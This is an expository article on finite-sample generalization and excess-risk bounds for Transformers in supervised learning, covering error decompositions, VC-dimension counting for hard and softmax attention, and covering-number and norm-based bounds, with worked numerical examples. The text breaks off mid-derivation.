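# Finite-sample error bounds for Transformers in supervised learning

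## What a finite-sample error bound says about a Transformer

A finite-sample error bound, also called a nonasymptotic bound, is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far a trained predictor's error can be from some benchmark, given N training examples. Statisticians have long had such bounds for simpler predictors, but bounds for Transformers are much more recent. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that underlies today's large language models, in 2017.

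The setting is supervised learning. Each example is an input x with a label y: an email and whether it is spam, or a molecule and its boiling point. The N training examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and so will any future example. A loss function scores a prediction f(x) against the true label. For classification it is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels it is often the squared difference (f(x) − y)². The *risk* R(f) is the expected loss on a new example. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can compute is the average loss on the training data,

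$$\hat R(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

A learner fixes a class H of candidate predictors, for example all Transformers of a certain size, and looks for the one with the lowest average training loss, called the *empirical risk minimizer*. A predictor's *generalization gap* is the difference between its risk and its average training loss. Its *excess risk* is its risk minus that of the best predictor, either in H or among all functions, and the theorems are very different depending on which is meant.

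### One Transformer block, with numbers

A Transformer takes in a list of T tokens, such as pieces of words, each in the form of d numbers, so a whole input has D = dT numbers. Write x₁, …, x_T for the tokens. A block first applies *attention*. It multiplies every token by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t=A_Q x_t,\qquad k_t=A_K x_t,\qquad v_t=A_V x_t.$$

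The product of token t's query with token j's key is a score, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}\exp(q_t\cdot k_l)},\qquad z_t=x_t+A_O\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{tj}\,v_j .$$

One such set of matrices is a *head*. A block with several heads adds up their outputs. The x_t at the front of the second formula is a *residual connection*, which carries the old token forward. Then a small *feed-forward layer* acts on each token separately:

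$$y_t=z_t+A_2\max(0,\;A_1 z_t+b_1)+b_2 .$$

As an example, suppose a block receives three tokens, x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1), and has one attention head whose four matrices are all the identity. The scores for the first token are 1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 2.718, so the weights are 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The weighted average of the tokens is (0.845, 0.578), and adding x₁ back gives z₁ = (1.845, 0.578). The feed-forward layer has a single unit, which subtracts the second number and 1 from the first number and replaces a negative result with 0. The layer then adds twice the unit's output to the second number. For the first token, the unit outputs 0.267, so the block outputs (1.845, 1.112). For the second token, attention followed by adding x₂ back gives (0.578, 1.845). The unit outputs 0, so this is also the block's output.

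The toy block has W = 23 parameters, sixteen in the head and seven in the feed-forward layer. A real model stacks L blocks and adds a *positional encoding* to the tokens before the first block, because the formulas above do not account for word order. One can get a single prediction by reading a fixed entry of the final output.

The papers do not all study this exact architecture, and a theorem about one design does not automatically carry over to another. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, keep the residual connections around both the attention and feed-forward parts. Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^{s,λ} Targets*, keep only the connection around attention and use deeper feed-forward parts. The model of Trauger and Tewari (2024), in *Sequence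 Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, has no residual connections and shrinks the token vectors to length at most 1 between layers.

### Three sources of error

Suppose the best function of all has risk 0.10, the best Transformer in H has 0.13, the empirical risk minimizer has 0.18, and the model that comes out of actual training has 0.19. The excess risk over the best of all is 0.09, and it splits into three parts. The class costs 0.03 (approximation error), the shortage of data costs 0.05 (estimation error), and the imperfect training costs 0.01 (optimization error). In symbols, with f* the best function of all, f_H the best in the class, f̂ the empirical risk minimizer and f̃ the trained model,

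$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_H)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_H)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimization}} .$$

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, added the third term to an older two-part split. A larger class lowers the first term and usually raises the second, while more data lowers only the second. The third can be negative, since a model that stops short of the minimum on the training data may do better on new data. Bottou and Bousquet were interested in the case where computing time runs out before the examples do. Optimizing less accurately can then reduce the total error, because it leaves time to process more examples.

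Transformer papers still split the error this way. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the same three parts, and *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* (2023) has a separate term for the error due to gradient descent. Many other theorems are about the empirical risk minimizer itself, so they take the optimization error to be zero.

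Approximation theorems usually measure a distance between functions, while excess risk under squared loss is a squared distance, a difference that is easy to overlook. If a Transformer is within 0.1 of the target everywhere, its approximation error contributes at most 0.01 to the excess risk.

### What kind of guarantee

A nonasymptotic bound holds at the actual sample size N. An asymptotic statement describes only a limit, such as excess risk tending to zero as N grows, so it can be true even if the predictor is useless at N = 1,000,000. Because the training data are random and an unlucky draw can mislead any method, a nonasymptotic bound must either hold with a stated probability, at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, or limit the expected excess risk, averaged over draws. The second kind is weaker for a user with only one dataset. If the average excess risk is at most 0.01, it follows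 with 95% confidence only that this dataset's excess risk is at most 0.2.

Many theorems that are nonasymptotic in form leave their constants unspecified, so no one can calculate a number from them. Lai and Sun call the number of heads in one of their constructions constant, meaning that it does not grow with the required accuracy. For inputs the size of the toy example (D = 6) and the least smooth targets they cover, their formula gives 5,103 heads in the first attention layer.

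The meaning of a bound depends just as much on which quantity the theorem bounds. Trauger and Tewari bound the generalization gap, which is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. A spam filter that passes every email has a tiny gap because its error rate is almost the same on both, but it catches no spam. A gap bound guarantees performance on new data only when added to the measured training loss. For example, if the training error is 2% and the gap is at most 6 percentage points, the error on new examples is at most 8%. A bound on the excess risk over the best possible function is stronger, but proving one requires assumptions about the unknown target function, usually about its smoothness.

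### The bound for a finite class

The basic proof takes only a few lines. Let every loss lie between 0 and 1. For one function f chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of N independent losses strays from its expectation:

$$\Pr\big(|R(f)-\hat R(f)|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

This does not apply to the trained predictor, as Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, points out, because that predictor depends on the sample. Training picks out exactly the functions whose training loss came out luckily low. The remedy is to demand that no function in the class strays. The chance that at least one of |H| functions strays is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2|H|e^(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

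$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

For 2^1000 functions, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 693.1 + 3.7 and the bound is 0.059. For a single function, the bound is 0.0043. Having 2^1000 functions to choose from makes the bound only about 14 times larger, because the number of functions enters the bound only through its logarithm. In base 2, this logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one function in the class.

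The bound g on the gap also gives a bound on the estimation error. The risk of the empirical risk minimizer is at most its training loss plus g. Its training loss is no higher than the training loss of the best function in the class, which is at most that function's risk plus g. So the estimation error is at most 2g, which is 0.118 here.

Computers store parameters with finite precision, so a Transformer class is finite in practice. With 16 bits for each of its 23 parameters, the toy block can represent at most 2^368 different functions, and the gap bound for N = 100,000 is 0.036. With a million parameters, the same formula gives 7.4. This bound is *vacuous*, meaning it adds nothing to what we know without data, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

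### Infinite classes

Counting bits is crude, since many settings of the weights give almost the same function. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* describes the general remedy as a reduction of the infinite case to finite sets. One way to do this uses the *covering number* C(r), the smallest number of functions such that every function in H lies within distance r of one of them. The finite-class bound applies to those C(r) functions. Any other function differs from its nearest neighbour by at most r. If the loss changes by at most λ times the change in the prediction, moving to that neighbour shifts the risk by at most λr and the training loss by at most λr. Hence

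$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2\lambda r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln C(r)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The functions f(x) = wx, with w, x and the labels all between 0 and 1, have λ = 1 under absolute loss |f(x) − y|. Fifty of them, with w = 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, cover the class at distance 0.01. With N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.026, of which 0.020 comes from the 2λr term. At distance 0.001, the cover needs 500 functions and the bound drops to 0.009. The rest of the bound grows only from 0.006 to 0.007, again because it depends on the logarithm of the number of functions. With W parameters instead of one, ln C(r) grows roughly in proportion to W.

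*Rademacher complexity* measures a class by how well it can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, to each training input, and let the class match the signs as well as it can:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(H)=\frac1N\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in H}\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

A single function has Rademacher complexity 0, and a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1. The class containing only the constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of about 0.0025 at N = 100,000. For losses of size at most c, Trauger and Tewari use the standard result that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus 4c√(2 ln(4/δ)/N). The last term alone is 0.037 for c = 1 and the same N and δ. They bound the complexity through covering numbers, by adding up the contributions of covers at many distances r. The two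 measures are thus more often combined than used as alternatives.

The third measure, *VC dimension*, is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive if x exceeds a threshold" have VC dimension 1, because they can give one point either label but can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Labelling v points in every way takes 2^v different functions, so a class of 2^1000 functions has VC dimension at most 1,000. An infinite class can also have a small VC dimension. For functions with numerical outputs, He and colleagues use the VC dimension p of the classifiers that decide whether f(x) lies above a given level y. If outputs lie between 0 and K, and N is at least p, the covering number on any N inputs is at most (eNK/(rp))^p, so its logarithm is at most p times a logarithmic factor. For Transformers,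 p depends on the number of parameters and operations, and parameter-counting bounds start from this dependence.

### The oracle inequality for squared loss

Under squared loss the best function of all is f₀(x), the average label for input x, and the excess risk of f is exactly the expected value of (f(x) − f₀(x))². The usual tool for this case is an *oracle inequality*, so called because it compares the learned predictor with the one an oracle who knew f₀ would pick from the class. A version with every constant written out is in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017). Let the labels be f₀(x) plus standard Gaussian noise, and let f₀ and all functions in H take values between 0 and F, with F at least 1. Then for any r between 0 and 1 with C(r) at least 3,

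$$\mathbb E\,[\text{excess risk}]\;\le\;4\left(\min_{f\in H}\mathbb E\big(f(x)-f_0(x)\big)^2+F^2\,\frac{18\ln C(r)+72}{N}+32\,rF+\Delta\right).$$

The first term is the approximation error, the second bounds the estimation error, and Δ is the expected amount by which the trained model's average training loss exceeds the minimum. The architecture affects the bound only through how closely the class can approximate f₀ and how large its covering number is, so most papers on the subject prove one theorem about each.

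The estimation term falls like 1/N, faster than the 1/√N of the finite-class bound, because He and colleagues compare the loss of f with the loss of f₀ on the same example. If f is close to f₀, the two losses are nearly equal, so their difference has little variance, and Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, can replace Hoeffding's. The probability that the error for one function in the cover exceeds t then shrinks like exp(−Nt/const) instead of exp(−2Nt²). Summing over the C(r) functions gives a t of order ln C(r)/N. For squared loss they take λ = 1, which holds only when predictions lie within 1/2 of the labels. A wider range increases the constant but does not change the power of N.

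The constants in these inequalities can be large. For the class of 2^1000 functions above, with F = 1, no approximation or optimization error, and N = 100,000, the inequality bounds the excess risk by 0.50. A predictor that always answers 1/2 has an excess risk of at most 0.25 on such a target without using any data, so the guarantee becomes informative only above about 200,000 examples. Lai and Sun's version holds with high probability rather than only on average. It multiplies the squared approximation error by 146 and the logarithm of the covering number by about 299 times the squared output bound, and adds further terms for the noise.

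### Fixed classes, growing classes and the meaning of a rate

If H stays the same while N grows, so does its covering number at a given r, and the estimation error falls like 1/√N or 1/N up to logarithms. The rate depends on the loss and the noise. Suppose every input is identical, labels are +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise, N is 10,000, and the class can output any number from −1 to 1. Under absolute loss, the best output is +1, and the empirical risk minimizer outputs the majority label in the sample. That label is −1 about 16% of the time, which raises the risk by 0.02, so the average excess risk is about 0.003. Under squared loss, the minimizer outputs the average label, and the average excess risk is 0.0001. If the gap between the probability of +1 and 1/2 shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows, the average excess risk falls like 1/√N under absolute loss and like 1/N under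 squared loss.

Bottou and Bousquet state that, in general, rates can lie anywhere between the two, depending on how tightly a function's excess risk controls the variance of its extra loss. The rate is also fast for a classifier with no training errors. Mohri's bound on its risk is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/N, which gives 0.007 instead of 0.059 for the class of 2^1000 functions.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a 1/N rate for Transformer classes of fixed size under assumptions that absolute loss satisfies. This result looks too strong given the coin example, which fits those assumptions because a one-head Transformer with a bounded final layer produces such an interval of outputs on a fixed input. The 1/N rate for absolute loss therefore needs a further condition on the noise. Squared loss doesn't need this extra condition when the best function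 lies in the class, because its curvature has the same effect.

However fast the estimation error falls, a fixed class never gets below its approximation error. To approach the best function of all, the class has to grow with N, and each new parameter must pay for itself. Lai and Sun show that a Transformer with about ε^(−D/s) parameters can come within ε of any target with Hölder smoothness s, a measure of how regular a function is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is then at most

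$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\varepsilon^{-D/s}}{N}.$$

The first term falls and the second rises as ε shrinks. They balance at ε = N^(−s/(2s+D)), which gives an excess risk of order N^(−2s/(2s+D)). For s = 1 and the six-number inputs of the toy example, this is N^(−1/4), or 0.056 at N = 100,000. The model then has about 5,600 parameters.

N^(−1/4) looks feeble beside 1/N, but no method can do better on this problem. The *minimax rate* is the fastest decrease of worst-case error that any method can achieve over a class of targets 𝓕, the rate at which

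$$\inf_{\text{methods }\hat f}\;\sup_{f_0\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E\,\big(\hat f(x)-f_0(x)\big)^2$$

falls with N. For targets of smoothness s in D dimensions it is N^(−2s/(2s+D)), so Lai and Sun's Transformers match it up to a factor (ln N)². A 1/N theorem for a fixed class has an easier benchmark, the best function in that class, and can hold while the excess risk over the best of all stays large forever. Ranking the two by exponent would be a mistake.

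Exponents can be compared when the targets, the benchmark and the assumptions on the data agree, but even then a slower exponent may come only from the proof. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025), which also allows dependent data, uses approximating Transformers of the same order of size, but its estimation term grows with the square of the parameter count. For independent data, balancing this term against the approximation error gives N^(−s/(s+D)), which is N^(−1/7) or 0.19 in the example above. This rate is slower because the estimate of the class's size is looser, not because the problem is harder. At realistic N, logarithmic factors can matter more than the exponent. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) removes a factor of (log N)⁶ from an earlier bound for ordinary networks that learn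 functions of limited slope. At N = 100,000, with natural logarithms, that factor is about 2.3 million.

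## Bounds that count parameters

Counting bits gives a bound only for weights of limited precision, because a real-valued weight can hold unlimited information. For example, the classifiers that output 1 when sin(wx) is positive have a single parameter w but infinite VC dimension. For any n, there are n inputs that can be labeled in every possible way by varying w. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't bound the VC dimension, which also depends on what the model computes from them. In a Transformer, the most important part of that computation is how attention turns scores into attention weights.

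A finite VC dimension V is enough to guarantee learning, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, then a number of examples of order

$$\frac{V\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

brings the risk down to ε with probability 1 − δ. For the worst distribution, no method can manage with fewer than order (V + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Fifty years of research have largely settled how V depends on size for ordinary feed-forward networks. If the units output only 0 or 1, V is of order W log W at any depth. With ReLU units, which output max(0, z) as in the toy block, V lies between order LW log(W/L) and order LW log W. The bounds are much worse for sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped units.

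### Hard attention

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove a similar result for Transformers with ReLU units and *hard attention*, which averages only the tokens with the highest score. In the toy block, the first token's scores were 1, 0 and 1, so hard attention would give weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. With constants c₁ and c₂ that they leave unspecified,

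$$c_1\,LW\log\frac{TW}{L}\;\le\;V\;\le\;c_2\,LW\log(TW).$$

The upper bound holds for every architecture with at most L blocks and W parameters. The lower bound holds for at least one architecture of each size, provided W is at least a constant times L. The model may have residual connections but not layer normalization, a rescaling of token vectors that most real models use. Its positional encoding is fixed, and its arithmetic is exact.

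The proof of the upper bound is a counting argument. Take v inputs that the class can label in all 2^v ways, hold them fixed, and let the weights vary. Only two things in the network change discretely: which tokens have the highest score for each query, and which ReLU units output 0. While these stay fixed, the network uses only additions and multiplications, so its output is a polynomial in the weights. Both depend on the signs of polynomials. For example, whether token p scores higher than token j for query i depends on the sign of q_i · (k_p − k_j). If the signs of all such differences stay the same, attention is an average with constant coefficients.

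Warren's theorem limits how many combinations of signs can occur. For m polynomials of degree at most k in W variables, with m at least W, the number of sign patterns is at most

$$2\left(\frac{2emk}{W}\right)^{W}.$$

Each of the ten polynomials θ − 1, θ − 2, …, θ − 10 in one variable can be positive, negative or zero, so in principle there could be 59,049 sign patterns. Only 21 occur, and the theorem's upper bound is 108. The number of polynomials affects the bound much less than the number of variables does, because only the number of variables is in the exponent.

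In Yang and colleagues' model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Comparing all visible pairs for every query takes about T³/6 polynomials per head and input, or 167 million for T = 1,000. There are at most W heads, so one layer has at most order vWT³ of these polynomials, plus order vWT for the ReLU units. Warren's theorem then says that the first layer cuts the space of weights into at most (c·vT³)^(2W) regions, for some constant c, within which no switch changes. Each later layer cuts every region again. The degree of the polynomials rises only by a constant per layer, because attention within a region has constant weights. Applying the theorem once more, to the v final outputs, shows that the number of labellings is at most about (c·vLT³)^(cLW). It must be at least 2^v, so

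$$v\;\le\;c\,LW\,(\log v+\log L+3\log T+1)$$

with a new constant c, and solving for v gives the upper bound.

The input length enters the bound through the T³ comparisons, and the logarithm turns the cube into a factor of 3. If a model with a million parameters goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, it makes a billion times as many comparisons, but LW log(TW) grows by only a third. The argument is more sensitive to the choice of feed-forward unit. Gated ReLU units multiply one number by the ReLU of another, so the degree can grow exponentially with depth, and the bound gains another factor of L.

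### Storing labels in a single weight

The lower bound comes from a network built to memorize. Each input has T − 1 context tokens, numbered from 0, and a final token that specifies a group and a layer. Context token t carries one binary digit of t, and the position of that digit depends on the input. For each group, the network has one weight that stores a list of token numbers, one per layer.

With T = 5, the context tokens are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with binary digits (lowest first) 00, 10, 01 and 11. Suppose the network has three layers and a group's six inputs should get the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Taken in pairs, these labels are the binary digits of 1, 3 and 2, so the group's weight is 0.132. The first layer multiplies the weight by 10 to get r = 1.32 and gives each token t the score 2rt − t², which is largest for the whole number nearest to r. The four scores are 0, 1.64, 1.28 and −1.08,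 so attention selects token 1. The feed-forward layer subtracts 1 and multiplies by 10, which leaves 3.2, so the second layer selects token 3. The third layer selects token 2 in the same way. The final token specifies a layer, and the network outputs the binary digit that it read in that layer. A different weight can produce any other set of six labels.

For general T, the construction uses base 2T instead of base 10. Each stored number controls about L log₂ T labels, and the rest of the network needs only order L weights, so nearly all the weights can be stored numbers. This gives the LW log T term. The remaining term, LW log(W/L), comes from the ordinary ReLU networks that a Transformer contains. The LW log T term shows that, in the worst case, input length multiplies the effect of the parameters rather than only adding to it. Edelman and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound of order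 log T, which left this question open.

This worst case relies heavily on exact arithmetic. A stored number takes about L log₂(2T) bits, which is 110 bits for ten layers and 1,025 tokens. With 16 bits per weight, the VC dimension is at most 16W at any depth and input length, or 16 million for a million weights. For the same million weights, with L = 10 and T = 1,000, LW log₂(TW) is about 300 million, even before the constant factor. So the bit count can give a tighter bound for models stored at finite precision, and the theorem is more useful for showing how capacity depends on the architecture when precision is unlimited.

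### Training on full chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Yang and colleagues extend their count to this case. The model receives T tokens and generates T′ more, the last of which is the answer. The training data include all T′ tokens. Under *teacher forcing*, the learner predicts each token from the correct text before it. The learner may choose any Transformer in the class that gets every token of every training example right. The theorem assumes that such a Transformer exists and does not account for the computation needed to find it.

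If the vocabulary is at most polynomial in W, the number of examples that suffices for an error rate of ε on final answers is of order

$$\frac{LW\log\big((T+T')W\big)}{\varepsilon},$$

up to a factor ln(1/ε) and a term for the confidence level. Here one example is a whole chain. A chain is right exactly when all T′ predictions from correct prefixes are right, so v chains amount to vT′ inputs to the same network. Warren's theorem then puts T′ inside the logarithm. An earlier general-purpose result by Joshi and colleagues would have cost an additional factor of log T′.

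The theorem bounds the probability of any mistake in the chain, which rules out a build-up of small errors. Without such a bound, a model that gets only 0.1% of tokens wrong could make a mistake in every chain of 1,000 tokens. The bound depends on the chosen model making no mistakes on the training data, so it does not cover a model with even a small training error.

Yang and colleagues also show that no other way of using the chains can do much better in the worst case, because every method needs order LW log((T+T′)W/L)/ε examples. In their hardest problems, the intermediate tokens depend on the input but not on the labels to be learned, so only the last token of a chain is informative. We can therefore conclude little about problems where the steps are informative. The result also doesn't measure the value of seeing the steps, because it is still unknown how many examples are needed to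 learn from final answers alone.

### Softmax attention

The counting argument fails at the first softmax attention layer. The attention weights contain exponentials of the scores, so the output is not a polynomial in the parameters, however finely we divide the parameter space. For two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, softmax gives the first token the weight 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁−s₂))), which is the sigmoid of s₁−s₂. A softmax Transformer can therefore simulate a sigmoid network, so it presents the same difficulty.

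Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, obtain an upper bound of order T⁴ for any fixed softmax architecture, with or without layer normalization. They first split the problem by the signs of the ReLU units, as before. They then introduce a new variable for every score and every attention weight, so that no exponential sits inside another and no divisions remain. A theorem by Khovanskii limits the number of separate pieces that the solutions of such equations can form. With q exponentials, the limit contains the factor

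$$2^{q(q-1)/2}.$$

Finally, a theorem by Karpinski and Macintyre bounds the VC dimension by twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces, plus a smaller term. The number of comparisons is in the base of a power in Warren's theorem, so it enters the bound only through a logarithm. Khovanskii's theorem has the square of the number of exponentials, q, in the exponent, so taking the logarithm leaves a term in q². Since every token attends to every other, q grows like T², where T is the number of tokens, and the bound grows like T⁴.

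The constant is also large. The quantity q is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of exponentials, which can be up to T² for each head in each layer. For the toy block, with three tokens, one head and 23 parameters, q is 207 and the bound exceeds 42,000. With 16-bit weights, the same block has a VC dimension of at most 368. The VC bound of He and colleagues also counts exponentials, and they acknowledge that it needs tightening.

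Dooley and colleagues' lower bound of order T is less informative than it looks, because they keep the learned weights fixed and vary the positional encoding. For any rule that depends only on how many 1s a string of T bits contains, some encoding makes the network compute that rule, so strings with 1, 2, …, T ones can receive any labels. Such an encoding has at least T adjustable numbers, so its ability to produce T arbitrary labels is unsurprising. Yang and colleagues' model has a fixed encoding. Their retrieval network should still work with softmax, because every lookup has a single highest score and multiplying the scores by a large constant brings softmax arbitrarily close to hard attention. That would give a lower bound of order LW log T for softmax with a fixed encoding, still very far below T⁴. Dooley and colleagues leave the gap between their bounds open, and point out that a similar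 gap for recurrent networks, posed as a problem in 1998, still seems to be open.

The two upper bounds lead to very different guarantees. Leaving out logarithmic factors in N and constants that depend on the architecture, Dooley and colleagues get a generalization gap of order

$$\frac{T^2}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ for softmax attention, and }\ \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}}\ \text{ for hard attention.}$$

At T = 1,000, the first expression falls below 1 only when N exceeds 10¹², while the second is 0.008 at N = 100,000. The difference may come entirely from the method of proof, because neither paper gives an example of a softmax Transformer with a fixed encoding and a fixed number of weights whose VC dimension grows like a power of T. The difference is therefore not evidence that softmax models need more data.

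The T⁴ bound does imply a limit on what softmax Transformers can compute. On strings of length T, the class of rules that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs has a VC dimension of order T⁵. This grows faster than the bound, so no fixed architecture can express all of these rules on long strings, even with exact real weights chosen separately for each length.

### Covering the class with a grid of weights

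Most regression proofs avoid these difficulties by limiting the size of the weights and inputs. Suppose every weight lies between −b and b, and moving every weight by at most η changes the output by at most Λη on every allowed input. The output is then *Lipschitz* in the parameters, with constant Λ. To cover the class at distance r, it is enough to round each weight to a grid that has a point within r/Λ of every allowed value. This takes about bΛ/r grid points per weight. Rounding up and combining all W weights gives

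$$\ln C(r)\;\le\;W\ln\frac{2b\Lambda}{r}.$$

Lai and Sun use this form, with separate limits for the embedding, attention and feed-forward weights. The exponentials in softmax cause no problem here, because only the slope of the output matters. The method does not work for hard attention, because a tiny change in the weights can change which token has the highest score and make the output jump, so no finite Λ exists.

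Depth enters through Λ. The simplest deep model multiplies a number x between −1 and 1 by L weights in turn, f(x) = w_L ⋯ w₂w₁x. Changing one weight by η changes the output by at most b^(L−1)η, so Λ = Lb^(L−1) and the logarithm is

$$\ln\frac{2b\Lambda}{r}=L\ln b+\ln\frac{2L}{r}.$$

With b = 2 and r = 0.01, this is 14.5 for ten layers and 79 for a hundred. Multiplying by W gives a leading term of LW ln b, so the product LW appears here as it did in the VC bound. With b = 1 the first term vanishes, and the value for a hundred layers is only 9.9 per weight.

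In a Transformer the dependence on depth is worse. Attention multiplies token vectors by one another, so its sensitivity depends on how large the vectors are, and without normalization they can grow by a constant factor in every layer. In Lai and Sun's formula for Λ, the exponents grow with the square of the number of attention layers. If L is the number of attention layers and m the depth of each feed-forward part, the limit on the feed-forward weights has the exponent m(L² + 3L + 3), and the input length has the exponent L² + 5L/2 + 3. For 12 attention layers and 1,000 tokens, the input-length factor alone adds about 1,200 to the logarithm for every weight, compared with 11 for a 16-bit weight in the bit count.

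Such a Λ makes the bound useless as a numerical guarantee but only slightly worsens the convergence rate. In Lai and Sun's regression proof, the number of attention layers equals T and stays fixed as N grows. As the target accuracy ε shrinks, the feed-forward depth grows like ln(1/ε) and the limit on the feed-forward weights grows like a power of 1/ε, so ln Λ grows like (ln(1/ε))². As a result, their rate is worse than the minimax rate by a factor of (ln N)².

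The grid argument fails if the inputs or weights have no limit. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, face this problem because their inputs are whole prompts, which can contain labels with Gaussian noise. They turn to the *pseudo-dimension* P, the version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical outputs. Using model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, they prove that P is finite for softmax Transformers with ReLU units or either of two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU. For the empirical risk minimizer, with its outputs cut off at the known range of the target, they show that the expected excess risk over the best of all predictors is at most

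$$2\times(\text{approximation error})+\frac{c\,(\ln N)^3\,P}{N}.$$

The second term tends to zero for any fixed architecture, even if the weights are unbounded. But the proof gives no value for P, so one cannot use it to calculate how many examples are enough. Ma and colleagues say that a more detailed analysis could bound P by a polynomial in the network's depth, width and number of heads.

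## Bounds that measure the size of the weights

A parameter count treats all weights alike, even one so close to zero that it hardly affects the output. Norm-based bounds limit the size of the weight matrices, and the number of weights enters only through a logarithm. For a d × d matrix of size at most B, and leaving out constants, the two kinds of bound on the generalization gap are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\ln B}{N}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{N}} .$$

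Trauger and Tewari give two reasons for wanting bounds of the second kind. These bounds can stay informative for a model with far more weights than examples. They also tighten in proportion if training produces small weights, whereas smaller weights affect bounds of the first kind only through a logarithm. However, B depends on how one measures a matrix, and some measures give large values for ordinary matrices.

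### Five matrix norms

The 1-norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the 2-norm is its ordinary length, and the ∞-norm is its largest absolute value. The (q, p) norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖_{q,p}, takes the q-norm of each column and then the p-norm of the resulting list. The table gives five norms for three 64 × 64 matrices.

| Norm | Definition | Identity matrix | A single entry of 1, the rest 0 | All entries 1/64 |
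|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | largest factor by which the matrix lengthens a vector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of squared entries | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, ∞) | largest sum of absolute values in a column | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | sum of the column lengths | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | sum of the absolute values of all entries | 64 | 1 | 64 |

The spectral norm of a matrix is at most its Frobenius norm, which is at most its (2, 1) norm, which is at most its (1, 1) norm. Most of the proofs below need the (2, 1) or (1, 1) norm for at least some matrices.

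### Covering one attention head

The argument for a single head comes from *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2022). Trauger and Tewari's variant is easier to follow. The model makes its prediction at an extra input token x₀. Let Q = A_KᵀA_Q be the combined query-key matrix, so that token t has the score x_t · Qx₀. The head averages the tokens, weighted by the softmax of their scores, and then applies a value matrix, an activation function with slope at most L_σ, an output matrix and a final vector of weights. Suppose every token has length at most B_x and ‖Q‖_{1,1} is at most B.

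The first task is to cover the linear maps x ↦ Qx. Any allowed Q is a weighted average of 2d² + 1 simple matrices, namely the zero matrix and those with a single nonzero entry of B or −B. Draw k of these at random, with the weights as probabilities, and average them. The expected squared Frobenius distance from Q is at most B²/k, so at least one draw comes that close. This argument is known as Maurey's lemma. There are at most (2d² + 1)^k such averages, and an error of η in the matrix changes Qx by at most B_xη. Ignoring the rounding of k to a whole number, a cover at distance r therefore needs

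$$\ln C_{\text{lin}}(r)\le\frac{B^2B_x^2}{r^2}\,\ln(2d^2+1).$$

For d = 64, B = B_x = 1 and r = 0.1, k is 100, so 100 choices are enough to describe a matrix of 4,096 entries to this accuracy.

Softmax comes next. For any two lists of scores u and v, of any length,

$$\|\text{softmax}(u)-\text{softmax}(v)\|_1\le 2\,\|u-v\|_\infty .$$

In the toy block, raising the first of the scores 1, 0 and 1 by 0.1 changes the three weights by a total of 0.049, which is below the inequality's limit of 0.2. The number of tokens does not appear in the inequality because the weights always add up to 1.

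Now replace Q by its nearest neighbour Q̂ in the cover. Each score changes by at most B_x‖(Q − Q̂)x₀‖, so the weights change by at most twice that in total. Since no token is longer than B_x, the average of the tokens changes by at most 2B_x²‖(Q − Q̂)x₀‖. A cover of the attention step at distance r thus needs a cover of the linear maps at distance r/(2B_x²), which gives

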